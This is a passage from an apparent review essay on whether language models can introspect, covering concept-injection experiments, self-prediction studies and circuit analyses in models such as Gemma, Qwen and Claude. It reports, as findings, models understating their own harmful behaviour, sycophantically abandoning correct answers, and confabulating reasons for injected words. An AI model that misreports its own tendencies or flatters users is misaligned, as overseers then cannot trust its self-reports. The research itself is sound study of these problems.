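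The remaining questions asked what a direction in the activations represents. A good answer might be "names of cities". For these questions, Li and colleagues compared how well several models explained Llama-3.1-8B. One column of the table gives a grader's score for explanations of directions that were not in the training data but were of the same kind. The other shows how well the explanations predicted when a full activation vector, which the training did not cover, would be strongly present.

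| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Unseen directions (0–100) | Complete activations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, best set-up | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The largest model did not explain the small model better than the small model explained itself. But the earlier relative did just as well as the small model, which is inconsistent with a strict notion of privileged access. Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how similar the activations of the explainer and the target are. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model supports this conclusion. That model could only read the smaller model's activations through a learned conversion, and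 its score on unseen directions rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained the conversion to align the two models' activations.

The experiment also differs from a model noticing its own state. The researchers extracted a vector from the target model and inserted it into the explainer as if it were a word in the prompt. The explainer then translated it into English. The target was a frozen copy, so the explainer described the model it had been before fine-tuning. The experiment does show that a model can learn to describe its own activations from little training data. With 0.8% of the data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the different measures, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

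A weak incentive could be enough to produce self-description if the skill is easy to learn. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024), an essay that discusses work from late 2025 despite its date, gives a reason why it might be. A model can describe itself with the representations it already uses to understand language, while an outside model first has to learn to translate them. But Li doubts that ordinary post-training would produce skills that require the model to locate something, such as the circuit behind an answer. Those skills probably need dedicated training.

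Two tests point in different directions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved on unseen claims, but each learned to predict the other model as well as that model predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers and measured how much the explanations helped third models predict the explainers' behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of its answers by models from other families, even when those models were stronger.

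Some of that advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had the advantage. Similarity is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the comparison used models from other families, which are the least likely to behave like the model being explained. The result would be more convincing if closely related models had also failed to match the model's own explanations.

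### Learned tendencies

Models can describe tendencies they acquired through fine-tuning. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, without any text that labelled the choices as risky or cautious. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse with significant accuracy. Models that had learned to write insecure code similarly stated that their code was insecure.

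The descriptions were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models had generalised from behaviour to self-description. Song and colleagues suggest one of several ways this could have happened. The pretraining text may already have linked insecure code with statements about writing insecure code, so that training on the code also made the statements more likely. This would be a case of the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warned about.

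Plunkett and colleagues made guessing harder with the design that Atkinson and colleagues also used, in which a model learns the choices of 100 invented decision-makers but never sees the weights behind them. Each decision-maker, such as Macbeth buying a flat, had random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher value of

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

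where ω stands for the weights and o for the attributes of the option. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models had actually learned from new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
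|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used the reports of half the decision-makers, and the figures come from the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new decision-makers, whose preferences the models had to supply from their own ideas about things like which cereal Jean Valjean would like. For these decision-makers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

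These are good reports, and a model can't have inferred the weights from its own answers when it made its choices and its reports in separate conversations. It is less clear that the reports are about the model. The training data implied the weights, so a model could infer that Macbeth likes low ceilings just as it could infer a character's tastes from a novel. Binder and colleagues don't count a fact as introspective if another model could learn it from the same training data. Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones, but did not test whether GPT-4o-mini could report GPT-4o's weights as well as GPT-4o could. They say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

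*Me, Myself, and π* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its replies with arbitrary words. The model also became better at saying what its first or second word would be, although that question had not appeared in training. This small experiment shows that ordinary training can produce self-knowledge without rewarding self-access, whatever the mechanism.

Accurate descriptions of learned tendencies are strong evidence that models generalise from how they behave to what they say about themselves, but only weak evidence that they read any internal state while reporting. Even if choices and reports draw on the same stored preferences, as the results of Atkinson and colleagues suggest, those preferences are lasting dispositions rather than temporary states like an injected concept.

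### Agents, and whether larger models know themselves better

If long tasks taught models to introspect, the newest and most capable models should know best how they behave as agents. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closest to testing this. They ran twelve model configurations on nine behavioural tests, several of which had the model act as an agent. The configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without brief reasoning.

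Each test measured how often a model did something under different conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushed back. The models then predicted these rates, and their score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' predictions about themselves matched the tested model's behavior.

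| What the predictor saw | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Blandfort and Pawar found that asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself also biased the answers, with models reporting harmful behaviour 15 points less often for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models predicted themselves only 0.02 better than smaller ones, which was not a significant difference. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that larger models have a better theory of how AI assistants behave but no better idea of which tendencies are their own.

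Such a null result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. Models were nearly alike on the test of which exam subjects they find hard. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The average of the other models' actual scores predicted a model's scores with a correlation of 0.83, while the model's own predictions reached 0.43 after it had seen the exact questions. An agent deciding which subjects to delegate would do better to consult other models' test results than its own opinion. This resembles the COBOL case, except that self-access could add even less here.

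On two tests of whether agents follow a policy, up to 97% of the variation was specific to the model, which left a lot for self-knowledge to predict. After the models saw the test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.11 and 0.22. When the question was about agents in general, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.02. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well as its own did, at 0.24 and 0.21, so the small gain from asking models about themselves may not reflect self-access. The models also saw only the opening of each task, and forecasting a long interaction from there would be hard even with good self-access.

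A record of past behaviour helped more than a description, but again the model had no special advantage. Given its own measured history, a model scored 0.19 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, scored 0.28. Fine-tuning models on such records taught them to predict the behaviour the records covered, but it also changed that behaviour, so a tuned model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before tuning.

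The study is biased towards finding no self-knowledge. Many of its questions are about misconduct, which post-training teaches models to deny, and none are about how many steps a task will take or when the model will get stuck. A model might also plan using self-knowledge that it can't express as a percentage. Even so, the tests cover the situations where self-knowledge should help most according to the argument from agents, and the most capable models had no measurable advantage in them.

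In other studies, too, size was a poor guide to self-access. In *Me, Myself, and π*, models without fine-tuning predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021), but the study did not control for similarity between models. Scores also did not rise with size. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 60.4% at predicting a particular word of a reply, while Hermes 4 (405 billion) scored 38.2%. Plunkett and colleagues found almost no difference between GPT-4o and its smaller version. Song and colleagues found no self-specific effect when they looked only at their largest models.

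Song and colleagues also show how a trend with size could mislead. Larger models' judgements about sentences agreed better with the probabilities of larger models in general. Anyone who compared each model only with itself could have mistaken this for introspection growing with scale, when the larger models were probably just better at understanding the question and at English.

One result fits a capability threshold. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 points better than another model did, and it was worse than the newer models at tracking changes in its behaviour. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak for the two steps of self-simulation. If so, a general ability to chain reasoning steps would explain why self-prediction appears only in more capable models. The evidence so far favours the view that models use well-generalised self-knowledge, and self-simulation for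 short answers, over the view that they read their internal states directly.

Self-prediction could still help a model notice changes to its activations, since a network that computes what it would normally answer has something to compare an altered state with. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to predict itself and another to predict a different model, then injecting concepts into both. If the need to model oneself rewards the kind of access that concept injection measures, the self-predicting copy should detect more of the injected concepts without making more false claims.

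## General capability or a dedicated mechanism

A model can predict its own answers without reading its internal state, and it can report an injection using circuits that mainly serve other purposes. If correct self-report needs only general skills, it should improve as those skills improve. If it needs its own circuitry, it will appear when training builds that circuitry, which might happen early, late or never.

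### Three positions and what they predict

The most sceptical position is that language models have no access to their own states. On this view, a model says true things about itself because it has learned how people and AI systems talk, or because it draws conclusions from text that anyone could read.

On a more moderate view, internal states do cause some self-reports, but through general-purpose machinery. A circuit that responds to an out-of-place word may respond the same way to an injected concept, and the model can then mention the oddity as it would mention an odd word.

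The most ambitious position is that training has built a dedicated mechanism, a set of circuits whose function is to read and report the model's own states. It would work somewhat like a sense directed inwards.

| Position | More capable models | Stage of training | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-access | Describe themselves better, but only as much as they describe similar models better | Pretraining supplies the talk, and post-training changes what models claim | Skill at describing oneself goes with skill at describing others |
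| General-purpose access | Improve gradually, with a different starting point for each task | Pretraining builds most of the parts, and later training teaches models to use them in reports | Between tasks that share parts, including tasks that are not about the model |
| Dedicated mechanism | Improve abruptly once the circuit forms, while large models without it fail | The ability appears when training starts to reward it | Between many kinds of self-report, but not to questions about text or other models |

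Capability is the least useful evidence for telling the three positions apart, because all three allow the best models to do best. A steady gain inside the network can also look like a jump when scores are given as percentages, as the log-odds calculation showed. Transfer between tasks is more useful evidence, because only the dedicated-mechanism position predicts that a model good at one kind of self-report will be good at other kinds but no better at judging anything else.

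Injection experiments count against the strict version of the no-access position. The model reads the same text with and without an injection, so the text can't explain a systematic difference in the first word of its reply. Someone who denies self-access then has to argue that the injection merely pushes the model towards answering yes. Godet found this in Mistral, but it fits the larger open models less well.

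### Five steps that must all succeed

The case for general capability starts with what a model must do to answer Lindsey's question correctly. It must represent the injected concept clearly enough for later layers to use it. It must understand an odd question, in which a researcher claims to put thoughts into its mind, as a question about its own processing. It must then compare the active concept with the conversation and find that the concept doesn't belong there. It must answer yes, although post-training may have taught it to deny having thoughts. Finally, it must name the concept in a coherent sentence.

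To notice that a concept is out of place, a model needs a good grasp of the conversation, because normal activations depend on the prompt. A concept of bread is unremarkable in a conversation about baking but out of place in one about neural networks. Detecting departures from one fixed pattern of activations would be easier. Lindsey points out that a single layer could do this by assigning a neuron to each direction of change.

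None of these steps is specific to self-report. Models need clear concepts, an understanding of unusual instructions and a sense of what fits a context for nearly everything they do. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, the whole chain succeeds with probability r⁵.

| Reliability of each step | Success of the whole chain | Expected successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 |
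| 72% | 19% | 9.7 |
| 90% | 59% | 29.5 |

A model in the first row would seem to lack the ability, and one in the second would score about as well as Opus 4.1. Yet success on any single step would rise only from 50% to 72%, which would not suggest a new mechanism. Smooth gains in ordinary skills can therefore make the ability appear late.

The steps are unlikely to be fully independent. A weak injection may disrupt the representation, the comparison and the naming together, and because those failures fall on the same trials, the whole chain succeeds more often than r⁵. One bad step can also produce the same score as five mediocre ones. If four steps work 95% of the time and the fifth only 24%, the model succeeds on about 20% of trials. Training that raised only the fifth step to 95% could bring that to about 77% without making the model more capable in general.

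In Gemma3-27B, for example, removing refusal behaviour raised the rate at which the model both detected and named an injection from 4.6% to 24.1%. If the removal affected only the model's willingness to say yes, the other four steps must together succeed on at least 24.1% of trials, or about 70% each on average, even if the model became perfectly willing. Its willingness before the removal was then at most about 19% (4.6 divided by 24.1). On these assumptions, Gemma had most of the required skills, and its original score mainly reflected what post-training had taught it to say.

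Other results suggest that size helps with some steps of self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. When the prompt required a rigid answer format, such as "Detection: Yes", Gemma's detection rate fell sharply but Qwen's did not. Following a strict format while answering a strange question is a general skill, and the larger model seems to be better at it.

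The five-step example shows only that general capability could explain why introspective self-report appears late. To find out whether it does, researchers have examined what information models have when they answer yes and which circuits produce that answer.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether detection and identification depend on the same process. They used 821 concepts, the 50 from Lindsey's study and 771 other nouns, and varied the injection layer and strength. They ran 61,575 trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection on control trials. Both often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

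The models' wrong guesses were often the same. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had partly detected the content, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "ocean" for "river". Instead, they seemed to detect that something was unusual and then fill in a typical noun.

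Qwen may favor "apple" simply because it is a stock example of a word. Without any injection, the model gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, though only 2.4% when asked to pick a random one. Injection also made it say yes on 22.7% of trials when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. Among the plain questions it normally answered no to, this was the only one where its yes rate rose much. Llama's habit is harder to explain, because it gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald leave open where the habit comes from.

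The very lenient grading weakens one part of their argument. They told the grading model to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "hamburger" counted as correct for "food". Related but inexact guesses therefore mostly counted as correct, so the guesses marked wrong were unrelated to the injected concept partly by definition. But lenient grading can't explain why three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were the same fruit, and correct answers were much rarer than detections even under this grading.

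Three further experiments separate detection from identification more directly. In the first, the researchers put the concept into the conversation. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok", and they replaced this with the injected word, such as "Bread". The word alone never led either model to claim an injection on control trials. When they also injected the concept, identification improved more than detection did:

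| Model and measure | Layer with the largest gain | "Ok" in the conversation | Concept word in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, detection | 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, correct concept | 35 | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama, detection | 40 | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama, correct concept | 40 | 8.1% | 17.4% |

This difference remains on the log-odds scale. For Llama, the odds of a detection rose by a factor of 1.4, and the odds of naming the right concept by a factor of 2.4. The visible word mainly helped the model name the concept after it had noticed something.

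They also stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, so it was no longer active during the reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. At layers 20 to 40, where Qwen detects injections most often, stopping early made no significant difference to the mentions. This suggests that with injections at the later layers, a correct name often comes from the continuing push towards the concept, much as Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the bridge.

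The timing of the answers fits the same account. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply. Correct names took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. For many replies, the grader could tell from the first word whether Qwen was claiming a detection. Qwen seems to decide early that something has happened and to answer "apple" unless the injection has had time to push it towards another word.

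Some information about the content does survive inside a network. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model pick the injected concept from a list of nine, its choice carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the passage on introspection, out of a possible 3.17. The injection had already ended, so it could not have been influencing the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that generic noise can't explain the result. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an injection persist, but argue that they may make a word more likely without the model recognising anything. Both views could be right, because the information may be present in the network but unavailable to whatever process decides whether an injection took place.

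It is also doubtful that the signal is about the model itself, since at many layers Qwen said yes as often about another model as about itself. At some early layers it said yes much more often about itself, and an earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper took this gap as evidence of direct access. They later found a simpler explanation in prompt length. The prompt about the other model was longer, and Qwen's yes rate also fell when they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt. A short prompt about another model produced far more yeses than the long one, though often still fewer than the original question about Qwen itself. They now say they are less confident of direct access.

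A dedicated self-access mechanism should distinguish the model's own state from another model's. A general sense that something is odd would not, because the model would have to work out from the question what the oddness is about. The equal rates at some layers could also occur without any recognition, if the model merely tends to say yes to questions about injections.

### Switching off a default "no"

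*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides the best evidence for a more specific mechanism because it traces the model's answer through the network. The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, usually at layer 37 of 62, and looked for the parts of later layers that affect whether the model says it detects an injected concept.

One experiment tested a simple alternative, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model agree. In that case, if the difference between two concepts, A minus B, makes Gemma say yes, then the opposite vector, B minus A, should not. Yet both vectors produced detections in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it detects badly. Something in the network must therefore respond to several kinds of disturbance, regardless of direction.

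To find the mechanism, the researchers used a tool that breaks a layer's computation into small components, called features, each of which becomes active for a particular kind of pattern. One group of features, which they call gates, pushes the answer towards "no". Gates are typically most active without an injection and weaken as an injection gets stronger. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, Gemma claimed an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. The features that most strongly promote "yes" had no comparable effect. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection when the gates push it less strongly towards "no".

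Many weak signals together remove the "no". The researchers call the features that carry these signals evidence carriers and count hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers right after the injection. Removing a few of the most important ones hardly changes detection. Removing all of them at once, tested on six concepts, roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Each carrier responds to its own kinds of disturbance, and together they cover many possible injections.

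Naming the concept mostly uses a different pathway from detecting it. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates removed most detections but lowered naming accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar separation in the behaviour of other models.

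The two studies differ on how little detection depends on content. Gemma detected an injection of "trees" on 97% of trials and one of "monuments" on none, so the signal varies greatly between concepts, even if the model can't use it to identify which concept was injected.

In some respects this looks like a dedicated mechanism. The gates' characteristic response was much weaker in the base model, and the paper's summary describes the circuit as absent there. The circuit developed during post-training, and preference optimisation was enough to produce the ability in OLMo. The circuit also remained after refusal behaviour was removed, so it isn't a by-product of that behaviour.

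But the circuit seems to be built from features that have other uses in ordinary text. Many gates correspond to text that comes before or inside negative answers to questions in general. The carriers include features for geological terms, which respond to an injection of "granite", and others for interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. Post-training seems to have arranged these features so that enough evidence of something unusual can override a "no".

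Such an arrangement would be useful for more than questions about injected thoughts. When a user asks whether a contract contains a contradiction, or whether the model knows a certain person, a cautious "no" that evidence can overturn is also a good policy. If the same gates open for those questions, Gemma is applying general-purpose machinery to itself. The mechanism would count as dedicated if the gates opened only for questions about Gemma's own state. The researchers caution that the mechanism may not extend to other introspective behaviour, and they did not find out how post-training produces the mechanism.

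### What a model can put into words

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), examines which parts of its activations a model can report, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in separate processes but shares a few contents in a "workspace" that many processes can read. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts the control of posture and breathing, which we don't notice, with a plan we make deliberately and can describe.

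The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same token or any later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) denotes the activations at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) denotes the activations at token t′ in the last layer. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Each vector represents how ready the model is to output its word now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to how one text uses a concept. Only about 25 of these vectors are strongly active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

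The small part of a concept vector that is built from word vectors had most of the effect on the model's reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Inside the network, they replaced the chosen item with another, such as soccer with rugby. When they made the swap with the word vectors themselves, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials. They then made full concept vectors as Lindsey had done and split each into a part built from word vectors and a remainder. Swaps using the first part succeeded on 59% of trials, although it held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swaps using the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded on 5%, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the part built from word vectors.

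The researchers acknowledge that some of this is true by construction, since they selected the vectors for their effect on what the model says. But the same representations are also used in reasoning. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes Claude having to work out how many legs a spider has without the word "spider" appearing in its reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the model gave. Suppressing this part of the activations left Claude able to write fluently but unable to make multi-step inferences.

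If a model reports from the same store of concepts that it reasons with, it doesn't need a special channel for self-report. Self-report would then also depend on capability, because a model that is better at reasoning silently would keep more in a form that it can put into words. One experiment suggests such a link. When models were told to think about a concept or a sum while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept or the answer appeared among the active word vectors more often in larger models. Lindsey found the opposite trend in a similar task, but he measured alignment with the full concept vector, most of which a model apparently can't report.

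The study also includes an injection experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than any model in Lindsey's comparison. This is an exception to the general lack of injection results for recent Claude models. The researchers injected a word vector, such as the one for lightning, while the model read the user's message. The model named the injected concept in most trials, and only at the point where its reply called for a concept. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", similar to Qwen's "apple". The score isn't comparable to the 20% for Opus 4.1 because the researchers supplied the claim of having detected a thought and looked at which concept came next. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can name an injected concept, but provides little evidence about whether it can notice one.

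Some attention heads pass these word-like representations from one token to later ones. Switching off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that do this most lowered the rate at which the model reported the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

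These heads seem to specialise in making many kinds of information widely available, which supports reasoning as well as self-report. Self-report was damaged while ordinary prediction was little affected, as we would expect if the heads were a dedicated mechanism for self-report. But ordinary prediction is a poor test of this, because a model can predict most words without any silent reasoning.

### Comparison with human introspection

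Psychologists and philosophers have long disputed whether people have the dedicated mechanism that language models may lack. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgements and fill the gap with plausible explanations. In one of their studies, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Opus 4.1 did something similar when it invented reasons for having thought of a word that Lindsey had put into its answer.

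The parallel is looser for injected thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know the causes of their behaviour, but accepted that people know a good deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are paying attention to. Qwen shows almost the reverse pattern, since it detects that something has disturbed its processing but usually misidentifies the injected thought.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they themselves think with the same faculty they use to work out what others think. In both cases the faculty relies on evidence. For other people this is what they say and do, and for ourselves it also includes inner speech and mental images, which others can't observe. On this interpretive theory of self-knowledge, we know our own thoughts better than other people's because we have more evidence about our own, but we can still misinterpret that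 evidence.

If models worked like this, self-report would appear late simply because understanding minds is a difficult general skill. Models would also get better at describing themselves and others together. This matches Blandfort and Pawar's finding that larger models had a better theory of AI assistants but no better idea of their own particular tendencies. Lindsey similarly conjectures that models report injected thoughts with the machinery they use to follow characters in stories. An interpretive faculty would also explain why Qwen says that another model has received an injection. Qwen would have evidence that something is odd and attribute the oddness to whichever mind the question mentions.

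Carruthers holds that evidence reaches the interpreting faculty because the brain broadcasts it widely. Sonnet 4.5 may have a counterpart to this broadcast, since the representations it can report are also widely available within its network, but no experiment has tested whether models interpret them in this way. The analogy also fails in one respect, because people interpret feelings, images and inner speech, whereas Gemma's "yes" seems to depend on hundreds of thousands of weak signals that the model need not be able to describe.

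If Carruthers is right, defining introspection as requiring a dedicated mechanism would exclude most human self-knowledge. A model's use of general-purpose machinery would then be no reason to deny that it introspects, though it would be a reason to expect mistakes.

### How far each position survives

The no-access position still explains much of how models describe themselves. Learned ways of talking and inference are enough to produce their reports about sampling temperature, forecasts of their behaviour as agents and explanations of their choices. But the position can't explain why changing only the activations leads Gemma or Opus 4.1 to report an injection, when control trials produce no such reports. A general bias towards answering yes doesn't explain Gemma's reports either, given the gates and the many kinds of disturbance that close them.

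A dedicated mechanism in the strong sense would let a model answer any question about its current thoughts. Lindsey considers this possibility and says his experiments provide no evidence for it. Trained reporting skills also transfer only narrowly, which counts against it. A weaker version is still possible for Gemma, where post-training may have built a circuit that handles only this kind of question.

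Lindsey's suggestion lies between the dedicated and general-purpose positions. He thinks the most mundane explanation of his results is that models have several circuits, each supporting one narrow introspective ability and sometimes borrowing from functions unrelated to introspection. A model could notice an injected thought with an anomaly detector. It could tell a thought from the text it is reading by using different attention heads for early and late layers, as models must do in many other tasks. It could judge whether it meant to write a word by comparing the word with its earlier prediction. It could hold a concept in mind on request with a mechanism that marks topics as worth attending to, which he suspects developed for requests to talk about something.

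His layer measurements partly support this. Checking intended words depended on an earlier layer than detecting injected thoughts did. But telling thoughts from text was most sensitive in the same layer as detection, so those two may share machinery. Gemma also has separate routes for noticing and naming, which is a division within a single task.

If there are several circuits, there is no reason to expect introspection to begin at a single level of capability. Each ability would appear once its own parts are good enough and some stage of training connects them to an answer. This fits the evidence that small models can locate an injection long before they volunteer that one took place. But separate circuits alone don't explain why the same two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, led on three of Lindsey's four tasks. If they produced those results, the models' common advantage probably lies outside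 the circuits, either in general capability or in shared post-training.

General-purpose access fits the largest share of the evidence, including the reused parts in Gemma's circuit, the confusion between misspelled sentences and injected ones, and the overlap between what Claude can report and what it can reason with. But almost any result is compatible with the claim that a model used some of its general skills, so the claim needs to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it.

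The five steps suggest a way to test whether self-report needs a dedicated mechanism. Researchers could take a family of models with the same kind of post-training and measure each step separately. They could test how well a classifier can read the concept from the activations, whether the model can explain the question in its own words, and how reliably it picks out a sentence that doesn't fit its context. They could estimate its willingness to report an injection from how often it says yes when told that one definitely occurred, and its naming ability by writing the claim of detection for it, as the Gemma study did. If the product of these scores predicted how often each model reports an injection correctly, a special mechanism would explain little. If the larger models did much better than their separate skills predicted and the smaller ones did not, that would be evidence that something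 specific to self-report develops with scale.
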